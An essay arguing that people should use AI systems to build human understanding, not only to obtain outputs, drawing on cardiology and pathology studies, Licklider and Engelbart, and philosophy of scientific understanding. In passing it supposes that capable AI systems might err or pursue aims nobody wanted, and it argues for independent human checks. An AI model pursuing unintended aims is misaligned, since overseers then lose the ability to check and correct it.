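# Using AI to Expand Human Understanding: The Case for Knowledge-Generating AI

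## Two ways of using a capable AI system

Knowledge-generating AI is AI that people use to increase their knowledge or understanding. Most AI instead supplies something people want, such as a program, a diagnosis or an answer, without anyone needing to learn anything. The case for knowledge-generating AI is that people should put much more effort into learning from AI systems as these systems overtake them at more and more kinds of intellectual work. The argument draws on 1960s computer science, the philosophy of science and recent research into how AI systems work internally.

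A heart study from June 2026 illustrates the difference. An implanted defibrillator can stop a cardiac arrest, but it is hard to know who needs one. Cardiologists mostly decide from an ultrasound measurement of how well the heart pumps. Scientific American reported that a team led by Ziad Obermeyer at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an AI system to predict the risk of cardiac arrest from a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a routine recording of the heart's electrical activity. The system did better than the ultrasound test. According to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026), the 2.2% of patients with the highest risk scores had cardiac arrests at a rate of 7% a year, compared with 4.6% among patients with a poor ultrasound result.

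A hospital could simply run every ECG through the system, send the highest-scoring patients for further tests, and perhaps save lives without any doctor knowing what in the tracing had raised a patient's score. Obermeyer's team also trained another system to turn the predictions into patterns visible on an ordinary ECG. One of these patterns was new to cardiology. The end of the R wave, the main upward spike of the heartbeat, was slurred in one of the ECG's twelve views of the heart. Patient Care Online (2026) cautioned that doctors should not change their practice yet, because the work still needs prospective studies and randomized trials. But cardiologists can already look for the slurring and ask what causes it, even in clinics that have no AI system.

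Relying on the risk score is a *task-performing use* of AI, in which people use the system for its output, whether or not anyone learns from it. Studying the system until cardiologists can see the slurring for themselves is a *knowledge-generating use*, in which people come to know or understand something new to them. Both terms describe what people do with a system, so the same system can serve both uses. The knowledge need not be new to the world. A student who reads a chatbot's worked solution and can then solve the next problem alone has used the chatbot to generate knowledge, whereas just copying out the solution is a task-performing use.

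An older and more thoroughly examined case comes from bowel cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used 3,652 cases to develop a system trained on microscope slides and survival records, without specifying what in the tissue mattered. Its risk scores were useful but far from perfect, reaching 0.70 and 0.69 on two further sets of patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. Known warning signs, including tumour grade and spread to the lymph nodes, together explained only 18% of the variation in the scores. The team therefore used another network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance, and checked which groups were associated with high risk. One group stood out, showing clumps of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat. A computer measurement of that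 feature alone scored 0.66 and 0.68, close to the full system.

After practising on example images, people could also identify the feature with 87.0–95.5% accuracy. *Learning from deep learning* (Wulczyn and Liu, 2023) describes how Italian pathologists then studied the images and wrote their own scoring guidelines. The pathologists' scores predicted outcomes in a separate set of past patients.

The feature was less of a machine discovery than it first appeared, because pathologists in Germany had independently described a similar sign by eye: direct contact between tumour cells and fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, reviewed 175 of the published images and found that two thirds also met the human definition. Direct contact seems to matter, because where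 tumour cells lay near fat without touching it, the machine-derived feature had no clear link with worse survival in their patients. The pathologists' definition was more precise and offered the start of an explanation, since tumours that touch fat also show changes in how cells handle fatty acids. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, have since studied a different AI system using data from more than 4,000 patients. Among the cases they checked for tumour–fat contact, which routine scoring still does not capture, those with it had markedly higher risk scores.

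### Some vocabulary

The systems in both medical cases are *neural networks*, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with examples and adjusts the weights slightly until the outputs come close to the examples.

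A network's weights can hold knowledge that nobody deliberately put there. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) gives the small example of a network that learned from more than 50,000 fonts. It takes 40 numbers and produces a 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter, or 4,096 values. Representing so many fonts with so few numbers forces the network to find regularities in how people design type. When a user makes a capital A bolder, the network thickens the lines, lowers the crossbar and keeps the enclosed space above it open, as professional designers do so that the letter stays readable. Nobody programmed this rule, but a user can learn it by watching the letter change.

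When a network processes an input, each layer produces intermediate numbers called *activations*. These change with each input, while the weights stay fixed. *Interpretability* research examines the inside of a trained network to find out what it has learned and how it computes. For instance, the company Goodfire studied a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA in the blood, and came to suspect that the lengths of the DNA fragments carry a signal. To test this, its researchers trained a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone. It scored 0.78 on the same scale, where 0.5 is guesswork.

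A *language model* is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Given a goal and tools, such as the ability to run programs or search the web, it can work as an *agent*, which takes actions toward the goal, often over many steps. An *oracle* only answers questions. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an extreme oracle that correctly answers any question, such as which vaccine will work or what structure a protein has, but never explains why the answer is correct. They think people should use its answers, but that science would have lost something, because nobody could explain why the vaccine works or manage if the oracle went away.

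Mathematicians already have a way to trust an answer without understanding it. A *formal proof* is an argument written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The check establishes that the statement follows, provided the Lean version matches what its author meant, but a reader may still have no idea why the statement is true.

*Alignment* means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It is a separate problem from competence, since a very capable system could still pursue the wrong goal. The difference between the two kinds of use still matters for alignment, because someone has to judge whether a system is doing what people intended, and a person who cannot follow the system's work has little basis for judging that.

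### Where the idea comes from

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he supposedly spent thinking. He spent about 85% of that time preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. Once he had the graphs, he saw the answer immediately. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that computers take over the routine work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

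He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and he defended the partnership as an interim arrangement that could last 10 years or 500. He argued mainly that a person and a computer together would think more effectively than a person alone. This is a good reason for partnership as long as the person adds something, but not a reason to keep people thinking once a machine does better without them.

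*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gave comprehension a more central role. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to increase people's ability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it as far as they need to, and solve it. He gave the example of an architect who designs a building at a screen. The architect types in an excavation and watches it appear on a hillside, follows the future occupants through their day to see how the doors swing, and learns that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The computer does the calculations, and the architect understands his building far better than he could have from working on paper.

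Engelbart listed four means by which a culture extends what people can do: physical artifacts, language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and the artifacts, language and methods they use. In that system, a tool that gets a building drawn but leaves the architect worse at thinking about buildings damages part of what it was supposed to improve, because the architect's training and concepts are parts of the system too. Licklider's division of labour does not have this consequence.

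By the time of Carter and Nielsen's essay, neural networks were good enough to raise the question again. They contrasted "cognitive outsourcing", in which people hand a problem to the computer and take back the answer, with "cognitive transformation", in which people absorb new ways of representing things and then think with them. Their historical examples include Descartes's method of doing geometry with algebra and the diagrams that the physicist Richard Feynman invented for the interaction of light and matter. Licklider had conceded that machines might come to exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks. Carter and Nielsen argued that even then, changing how people think would remain worthwhile in itself, just as people value learning chess although computers play it better. They acknowledged that the technology still had far to go. Their font tool uses the rule about enclosed space but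 never states it, so the user has to spot it.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) aimed to teach people such hidden knowledge. They observed that most people treat AI systems as "problem-solving machines", and proposed treating them as "learning machines" and demanding that they teach the principles behind their decisions. In one of their examples, a system that diagnoses cancer better than specialists is already useful, but doctors who learned its reasons might make further advances that the system would not. They describe human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. Interpretability research had mostly studied the overlap, looking inside machines for ideas that people already had, and they wanted to find the machine knowledge outside it.

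People may not always have much to learn from a capable AI system. Schut and colleagues note that a machine can surpass people through computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, or knowledge that people lack. People can learn little from a program that wins only by checking more possibilities than anyone could, and the proposal by Schut and colleagues concerns the other two cases. They tried it on AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself the game, with four grandmasters as the students.

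### Why the question presses now

For most of this history, machines were behind people. One of the impressive programs Licklider could cite in 1960 proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. In December 2026, AI systems settle famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of research, from generating hypotheses to writing papers. Heidari and Mohseni recount that in October OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model, many of them with proofs in Lean. A computer can check Lean proofs before any mathematician understands them. When people did the research themselves, they gained some understanding along with the results, but a field can now accumulate correct results that none of its members can explain.

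Heidari and Mohseni deliberately assume that AI already does the main work of science better than human researchers, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort. This assumption is sensible because any case for human understanding that rests on AI's present mistakes will weaken as models improve. It also makes the questions harder. If machines do the work better, why should it matter whether people understand it? What do people lose, individually and as a community, by relying on systems whose work they cannot follow? And what can keep them informed when the systems are ahead of them?

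## Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

Whether people lose anything by relying on correct results they cannot explain depends on how understanding differs from knowing that something is true. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with a house that burned down because of faulty wiring. One person learns the cause from a completely reliable witness, while an experienced electrician works it out by inspecting the ruins. Both know why the house burned down, but the electrician understands it better. She could probably say whether a different fuse would have prevented the fire, or whether the house next door is in danger.

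The example goes back to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Heidari and Mohseni draw the general point from his *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009). People can gain knowledge by testimony, or taking someone's word for it, but to understand something they must grasp it themselves. The distinction is less clear for easy subjects, since someone who already knows how bad wiring starts fires may understand this fire as soon as she hears the cause. Philosophers still debate whether testimony can pass on understanding itself or only the basis for it, as Boyd notes in *Group Understanding* (2019).

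Knowledge is more than true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* points out that a traveller who has only guessed the right road has a true belief about it, but may lose all confidence in that belief along the way.

### What a person has to grasp

According to the philosopher Finnur Dellsén (2016), in *Scientific Progress*, a person partly understands something if she grasps how to correctly explain or predict some aspects of it in the right sort of circumstances. To grasp an explanation, she must also be able to anticipate what would happen if the circumstances were somewhat different. Someone who has only memorised the steps cannot do this.

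Dellsén's example is the shadow of a flagpole. A person may know the height of the pole, the position of the sun, the length of the shadow and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and still not know how the first two determine the third. Hearing from a reliable source that these facts explain the shadow would not help. She needs to see that the pole, the shadow and the ray of light that just clears the top form a triangle, so that the shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. Then she can work out that a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a shadow of about 17 metres when it is at 30 degrees.

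Many philosophers tie understanding to explanation alone. Dellsén thinks this is too strict and counts some prediction as partial understanding. On this view, someone who can forecast changes in the weather from many different barometer readings understands the weather a little, although one lucky forecast would not be enough. Control, the ability to bring about a result, differs from both explanation and prediction. For example, someone can fix a computer by restarting it without knowing why that works.

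Grasping a theory also takes skill. Henk de Regt argues in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* (2018) that scientists understand phenomena by explaining them with theories that are intelligible to them, and that a theory is intelligible to scientists who have the skills to use it fruitfully. His test for intelligibility, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, is whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences in broad terms, without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Since intelligibility depends on skill, a community could stop understanding a theory even if it kept all its written records. It could also come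 to understand an old, baffling result once its members had better concepts.

De Regt and Dellsén differ on how much of an explanation has to be true. De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that a theory must above all be intelligible and need not be true. Dellsén allows simplifications only where they make no difference to what a theory explains. For instance, the standard ideal gas model ignores collisions between molecules but still correctly explains much of how real gases behave. Dellsén's stricter condition is safer for judging explanations from AI systems, because a false explanation can be easy to use and can make people feel they understand.

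### Does science advance by knowing more or by understanding more?

In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argued that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. This suggests that science would advance if an AI system produced a thousand correct results that nobody could explain, provided scientists accepted them on good grounds. Dellsén holds instead that science progresses only when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world than before.

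Dellsén tests the two views on cases where people have knowledge without understanding, or understanding without knowledge. Around Berlin, births outside hospitals have risen along with the number of storks. Anyone who reads the figures learns something true, but storks have nothing to do with births, so nobody can use the correlation to explain or predict anything. Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, is the opposite case. Einstein showed that moving molecules would make such particles jitter, but wrote that he had too little information to judge whether this was the motion people had observed. Physicists were also still disputing whether molecules existed. Dellsén concludes that Einstein increased understanding before he could claim to know either the theory or the phenomenon.

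The storks show only that trivial knowledge is not progress. Bird gave better examples for his view in a lecture abstract, *Scientific progress as the accumulation of scientific knowledge* (2022), where he pointed to modest advances in biology and astronomy that added knowledge without any new understanding. A machine's unexplained answer to a famous question seems closer to these than to the storks, and it would be odd to say that a field had made no progress by learning it. But Bird also grants, in a passage Dellsén quotes, that new knowledge is more significant when it brings understanding, other things being equal. Bird and Dellsén would therefore both think that a field with a thousand unexplained results still had something important to gain by understanding them.

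They disagree more deeply about what understanding is. Bird takes it to be knowledge of which causes, processes or laws brought something about. Emmerson, in *Understanding and scientific progress* (2022), also argues against Dellsén that understanding cannot be separated from knowledge. If Bird is right, an AI system could give people understanding just by reporting the cause. The burned house example is a problem for this view, because both people know the cause but one understands more.

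In a later chapter, *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén says that progress occurs when research enables the relevant members of society to understand something better. By this account, a machine's discovery can count as progress as fully as a person's if people understand more because of it.

### When a whole community understands

Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén and extend the idea from individuals to research communities. They think science should aim at "durable collective human understanding", by which they mean a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works. Members show this grasp by explaining, predicting and contesting claims. It has to be spread across the members, who sustain it by passing these abilities on.

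They divide understanding into three dimensions:

- *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim, with its assumptions, methods and limitations.
- *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge and evaluate the claim, and to reject it if necessary.
- *Capability retention* is the community's ability to keep exercising the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

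Heidari and Mohseni expect that heavy reliance on AI will most readily erode the second and third, because people can often still follow an AI system's results. A community that could switch between several companies' systems would satisfy their wording of the third, because it would not depend wholly on any particular one, but it might still be helpless without AI. Elsewhere they ask for more, for example that mathematicians be able to reproduce an argument without the machine. This stricter reading fits the rest of their definition better.

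Understanding is durable if each new generation of researchers acquires it. An archive is not enough, because some scientific skills are hard to write down and pass only from person to person. The understanding also has to be human. Even if AI systems one day counted as members of the scientific community, what they alone understood would not contribute to this aim. Finally, Heidari and Mohseni want understanding to serve human ends and values, because facts alone do not determine which questions are worth pursuing. They would leave the goals and uses of research to public institutions and the people it affects, and leave hypotheses, methods and interpretations to researchers. Both groups would share some choices, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences.

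The word "collective" needs the most defence, since grasping seems to happen inside one person's head. Boyd starts from the *USS Palau*, whose crew brought it safely to anchor after a serious malfunction, although nobody on the bridge could have done so alone. He argues that counting the members of a group who understand something does not always show whether the group understands it. Suppose one historian thinks that invaders brought down the Roman empire and a colleague blames corruption, when either cause would have been enough. Each partly understands the fall of Rome, but as a pair they cannot give a consistent explanation, at least until they argue it out and see that both causes were at work.

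Boyd instead compares a group's grasp of an idea to several people's grip on a rope. Four friends might pull a man out of a fast river when none of them could hold the rope alone. Similarly, a group grasps why something is so when its members have the claim and the reasons for it between them, and each recognises that she is contributing to a goal she could not reach alone. In a good garage, a brake specialist and a wheel alignment specialist may know little about each other's work, but together they can trace and explain a noise that comes from both the brakes and the alignment. If equally skilled mechanics distrust each other and barely talk, they may fix the noise without anyone being able to tell the owner what caused it.

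This reliance must be mutual. If one student does all the work on a group project, that student understands it and the group does not. Heidari and Mohseni draw a warning from Boyd's account that group understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. They therefore require that the human members jointly have this grasp and that the community as a whole be able to check and contest it. If an AI system does all of a research team's analysis, the human members, like the idle students, do not understand it.

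### Hard cases

Heidari and Mohseni's oracle, which answers every question correctly and never explains, would give people knowledge through the most reliable testimony possible. Comprehension would be missing, because nobody could explain the reasons or assumptions behind an answer. Critical assessment would be limited, because people could test a vaccine in a trial and keep a record of the oracle's successes but could not dispute its reasoning. Capability retention would depend on whether people kept up their own research. If they closed their laboratories, they could not carry on without the oracle.

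A community that stayed active could even use the oracle to build understanding. It could ask what would happen at half or twice the dose, or in patients with a different gene, and then look for a theory that fit the answers, much as scientists already do with experiments. But people would have to explain the results themselves, and Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that people might not be able to.

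Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni note that this is still true of lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. Both can look like precedents for relying on an oracle, but doctors have partial comprehension of them. Even without a full account of lithium's mechanism, they can explain the evidence that it works, who should avoid it and how much is dangerous. Critical assessment is possible because other doctors can repeat a trial and overturn its result. There is also capability retention, because people have the skill to use these drugs. An anaesthetist can also anticipate how a patient will respond to a larger or smaller dose, which Dellsén would count as partial understanding. If an AI system discovered a drug and people tested it in ordinary trials, doctors would be in about the same position as they are with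 lithium. Heidari and Mohseni would let them use it, as long as the scientific record labelled it as not yet understood.

A physicist who trusts a detector she could not build shows *epistemic dependence*, which means that she relies on others for beliefs she cannot check herself. She lacks all three dimensions for the detector, but her community has them. Heidari and Mohseni accept this kind of dependence because the community's engineers can explain the device, find its faults and build another, and she can question them. They reject the philosopher Ortmann's view that relying on AI requires only established reliability, because reliability may be enough for knowledge but does not supply understanding. Suppose the manufacturer let an AI system design the next detector, and none of its engineers could explain the design. The physicist might notice no difference in her laboratory, but her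 community would no longer understand the device.

A student who recites a proof from memory has learned little more than the words. She lacks comprehension because she cannot say why each step is there, and she lacks critical assessment because she would recite a faulty line just as confidently. She can reproduce this proof without a machine but cannot use its method on another problem, which is the most important part of capability retention. A mathematician who checks the proof line by line does better at critical assessment because she would catch the faulty line, but Heidari and Mohseni point out that she may still not learn why the theorem is true. One student who only recites does little harm while her teachers understand the proof, but if all the students only recite, nobody in the community will understand it once the teachers are gone.

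The hardest person to classify is the scientist who predicts well with a model but cannot say what drives its predictions. One example is a cardiologist who reads a risk score off a screen. She cannot anticipate what the score would be if the heart tracing were different, so the predictive ability lies in the model. She differs in this from the forecaster with the barometer, who understands a little by Dellsén's standard because she knows the rule herself and can say what a sudden drop in pressure would mean. The cardiologist lacks comprehension of what makes a patient high-risk. She has some critical assessment, since she can compare the scores with what happens to patients and abandon a model that does badly, but she cannot tell in advance where it will fail. She also lacks capability retention, because she cannot make the predictions without the model. If she works with the model long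 enough to anticipate its scores from the tracing, she gains a partial understanding of her own, even before she can explain the pattern.

### How to test for understanding

According to the philosopher Alison Hills, whose account Boyd summarises, people who understand why something is so can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the right conclusion from the evidence and, given the conclusion, supply the right explanation. They can also do both for a similar case they have not met before.

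Asking students to explain a result in their own words is a weak test of comprehension, because a student who recites from memory could memorise the explanation too. It helps to ask which assumption the result depends on most, and what would happen without it. Having students answer objections tests whether they can assess the result critically. Heidari and Mohseni propose that doctoral students also critique unfamiliar work, which is hard to rehearse. An examiner could also slip an error into a familiar proof and see whether the student finds it.

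The most direct way to test whether someone grasps a result, in Dellsén's sense, is to change the problem. Someone who grasps why a flagpole casts a shadow of a certain length on level ground should be able to say whether the shadow gets longer or shorter when the ground slopes away from the sun. If she knows only the formula, she may not know where to start.

Having students work without AI tests whether they can still do the work themselves. Heidari and Mohseni recommend oral defences of methods, and live analyses in qualifying examinations. They prefer this to policing whether students used AI, which nobody can verify. They also accept that people can gain real understanding with AI's help, so a student who learned everything from an AI tutor should pass if she can now do the work herself.

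No member of a community has to pass every test, but for each important claim, someone in the community must be able to explain it and answer objections. Specialists also need to solve problems that cross their fields, as the mechanics did with the noisy car. Some newcomers must be able to do these things by the time the present experts retire.

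## The argument that AI should serve human understanding

A community could live on correct answers that none of its members can explain, and it might not notice anything missing. The argument that people should want more than this from AI has five premises:

1. AI systems will do every core research task better than people can.
2. If people use these systems only for their output, they will understand less and less of what they depend on.
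3. People have good reasons to want understanding, and a supply of correct results does not satisfy those reasons.
4. Only understanding that people have themselves will satisfy them. An AI system cannot understand the world on people's behalf.
5. Keeping up human understanding costs less, in slower or fewer results, than losing it would.

The conclusion is that people should devote a substantial share of both AI's abilities and their own research effort to understanding what AI systems find. They should not let a field they depend on become one that nobody can understand.

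Most of this reasoning comes from Heidari and Mohseni, though not in this form. They concede Premise 1 to their opponents. It covers only competence, so a system could still make some errors or pursue aims that nobody wanted.

Premise 2 is a claim about how reliance affects people, and evidence could overturn it. Hardly anyone thinks understanding is worthless, so the deeper disagreements are about premises 4 and 5.

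### Three reasons to want understanding

The simplest reason AI should serve human understanding is that understanding is good in itself. Heidari and Mohseni, like the philosophers Pritchard and Kvanvig, treat it as an achievement whose value goes beyond the knowledge it brings. Someone who sees why there are infinitely many prime numbers has gained something, even if she already believed the theorem.

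This is hard to deny but also hard to apply, because it gives no way to weigh insight against, say, years of life. It also doesn't clearly favour keeping people at the frontier of research, because a student could have the same experience with the same old proof even if AI did all the new mathematics. In *The Legibility Problem*, Matthew Carter (2026) cites the philosopher Brandon Boesch's view that human curiosity can't be eradicated, so people will keep looking for explanations however good the machines become. A sceptic could reply that society may then leave understanding to enthusiasts, as it does with chess.

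People also need understanding to notice and fix problems. Suppose an AI system designs a soil bacterium that protects wheat from a fungus. It works for ten years, and then harvests start to fail. Agronomists who know how the bacterium works can check whether the fungus or the soil has changed. If they know only that it used to work, they have to go back to the system that designed it, and they have nothing to check its answer against if the system is at fault. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a good record does not guarantee that an AI system will stay accurate in new areas or that it pursues human ends. Confirming either requires a check that does not depend entirely on that system.

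Even if AI is better than people at every research task, people can still help check its results if they make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes ten errors in a thousand results and a second copy of it catches six. The remaining four are probably errors that neither copy can detect. A human reviewer who catches only three errors in ten, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's, would on average find about one of those four. An AI system from a different developer might do the same job better. This is therefore an argument for independent checks, and a reason to prefer human ones only while nobody can be sure that different AI systems do not share the same faults.

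Involving a person is not enough to provide such a check. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts two conditions for meaningful human control from the philosophers de Sio and van den Hoven. The system must demonstrably respond to the relevant human reasons, and its decision-making must be traceable to the technical and moral understanding of some of the people involved. A scientist who approves whatever the system proposes is "in the loop" but lacks the understanding the second condition requires.

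James Evans and Eamon Duede raise a related worry in "After Science" (*Science*, 2025). According to Heidari and Mohseni, Evans and Duede observe that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it, and may increasingly let them control it without understanding it. Understanding and control have long been distinct aims. *Between understanding and control* (2023) traces science back to two kinds of question, why something happened and how people can use it. Control depends on making quantitative predictions, isolating a system and reproducing an effect on demand, and none of these strictly requires an explanation.

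*Starting at Go*, an article about protein structure prediction, points out that X-rays transformed medicine long before quantum mechanics could explain them. Physicists eventually closed that gap between control and understanding. The new danger is a gap that keeps widening because AI systems deliver new powers faster than anyone can explain the old ones.

The remaining reason is collective self-determination. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. For example, voters might have to choose between two AI-designed plans to stop a river delta from sinking, one that deliberately floods farmland and another that relies on an engineered plant. If nobody can explain why either plan should work or how it might fail, the voters have to take the promised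 results on trust.

Voters would need to know what each plan would do, how certain that is and who would suffer if it went wrong, but not how the plant's roots hold silt. They would also need someone who could dispute the official answer. Self-determination therefore requires less detailed understanding than repairing failures does, but in many more people.

### If alignment were solved

Suppose researchers solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably did what people intended, and proved that they had. Heidari and Mohseni think the need to catch failures would then matter less, but the intrinsic value of understanding and the demands of self-determination would matter just as much.

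There would still be failures to catch, because a system with perfectly good intentions can be wrong, especially about something new. And if an AI system wrote the proof of its own alignment and only AI systems could follow it, people would have to trust the proof without being able to check it. Human understanding, at least of the method of checking, is therefore part of how people could reach this safer world, even if they needed less of it afterwards.

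Self-determination would still be a reason, but it would be much easier to satisfy. An honest and capable system could lay out the options, answer every voter's questions and help the opposition find the weak points in a plan. Heidari and Mohseni also use self-determination mainly to argue that people should make the decisions. They base the case for understanding how things work on its intrinsic value and its use in correcting failures. If most of the worry about failures were gone, that case would depend mostly on intrinsic value, which is the hardest of the reasons to weigh against a cure. A proof of alignment would therefore weaken their argument more than they suggest.

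Solving alignment would not remove every reason for AI to serve human understanding. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* distinguishes the danger that AI systems act against people from the prospect that well-behaved systems make human scientists obsolete by producing discoveries too complex for anyone to understand. Obsolescence would be a loss to people who value taking part in discovery, though it probably wouldn't persuade a patient to wait for treatment. Nobody has yet proved that alignment is solved, so for now all the reasons apply.

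### Results first, and the cost of delay

The opposing view is that results matter more than who understands them. An advocate might give the example of a diabetic who takes metformin. She does not know how it works and, as Matthew Carter notes, nobody fully does, although people have taken the drug for more than 70 years. Like almost everyone on almost every subject, she has always relied on research she does not understand. Whether the answers come from a professor or a machine makes no difference to her health, as long as they are right. The advocate would add that only a small number of specialists stand to lose understanding, and that preserving it makes patients wait longer for treatments.

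Insisting on a human role could also make the results worse. Matthew Carter recalls that in 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a chess tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. After AlphaZero appeared in 2017, a human partner added nothing. Research is messier than chess, but under premise 1 a human partner would eventually add nothing there either.

Some philosophers would call an AI system's results knowledge even if nobody understands why they are true. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, produces scientific knowledge without revealing the principles behind its success. The paper draws on Bird, who measures scientific progress by accumulated knowledge and does not think all of that knowledge must be in individual minds.

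Results may even be the quickest route to understanding. In *A panel discussion on AI for science*, the theorist Srolovitz says he used to consider AI anti-scientific because it gave answers without understanding. He changed his mind when he saw that having many trustworthy answers gives theorists hints, much as simulations let them see an answer before they have a theory. *Starting at Go* compares AlphaFold to Kepler, whose laws predicted planetary orbits before Newton could explain them.

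The article adds that Kepler's laws reached their full power only once Newton had extracted the principles behind them. This is a good argument for having explanations, but it doesn't yet show that people need to have them, because under premise 1 an AI system could do both Kepler's work and Newton's. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), Botvinick and Gershman say that accurate predictions without human insight might be fine for engineering, but that basic science aims at human understanding and should not give that up. They concede a good deal here, since much of what the public wants from research, including cures, is closer to engineering.

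The harm caused by delay is therefore the hardest objection to premise 5. In an invented example, a disease kills 100,000 people a year. Full automation would produce a cure in six years, whereas research that people followed at every step would take ten, and 400,000 more people would die in the meantime.

On the other side, suppose there is a 2% chance that the cure has a hidden flaw that would kill 2 million people before anyone found it. Researchers who understood the field would catch such a flaw half the time, but nobody would catch it in a field that people couldn't check. On average, human understanding would save 0.02 × 0.5 × 2,000,000 = 20,000 lives, while speed would save twenty times as many. With the same odds, waiting would save more lives only if the flaw would kill more than 40 million people.

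But people can sometimes use a cure without waiting to understand it and still work on understanding it. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use an AI-found treatment as soon as trials showed that it worked, while researchers kept studying why. If that research took up enough staff and computing time to delay the cure by six months, the delay would lead to 50,000 deaths instead of 400,000.

| What people do (invented numbers) | Lives lost to delay | Share of flaws people catch | Deaths from a flaw needed to justify the delay |
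|---|---|---|---|
| Wait four years until they understand the cure | 400,000 | 1 in 2 | 40 million |
| Work on understanding alongside, with a six-month delay | 50,000 | 1 in 2 | 5 million |
| The same, but people rarely catch flaws | 50,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 million |

Prioritizing speed is better if trials and AI checkers find nearly every flaw, the harm stays with the patients who took the treatment, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Most medicines meet these conditions. Prioritizing human understanding is better when the harm can spread or nobody can undo it, as with an engineered microbe, a change to a staple crop or the design of the next AI system, but only if people catch flaws that the machines miss. The catch rate in the table matters as much as the size of the disaster, and premise 1 gives some reason to fear that it would be low. Adding more diseases does not change the comparison,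 since the gains grow along with the risks, unless all the cures share a single flaw that leaves medicine with no alternative.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) stresses the harm of delay, comparing the development of AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people already alive, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that counting healthy life-years leaves out other things people care about, including "wanting to live in a world which they understand". The reply accepted that people have such preferences. Still, many people would presumably give up a good deal of understanding for extra decades of life. A better answer to Bostrom is that the odds of surviving the surgery can improve. His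 own models allow for progress in safety, and people who can follow what AI systems are doing may be able to speed up that progress.

Heidari and Mohseni's reply to the objection works for most treatments, because using a cure before anyone understands it avoids most of the delay. They admit that some cost remains, since money spent explaining a working result can't go toward finding the next one. They also concede that in an extreme emergency people may be right to put speed ahead of understanding in the research itself. With these concessions, their argument supports putting moderate resources into understanding everywhere, and a lot only where a mistake could be very large or permanent.

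### Trusting experts and trusting machines

People already depend on experts they cannot check, so depending on AI may seem nothing new. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is the classic defence of relying on experts. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, but he had no evidence for either. After a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus", he doubted that he could ever obtain the evidence for relativity. He argued that his beliefs were still rational because he had good reason to believe that other people had good reasons for them. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

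Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on 47 rare particle events. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or else the community knows it and no single member does.

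He set one condition that causes trouble for AI. A chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. If a patient trusts her doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who trusts a published trial, then somebody must actually have run the trial.

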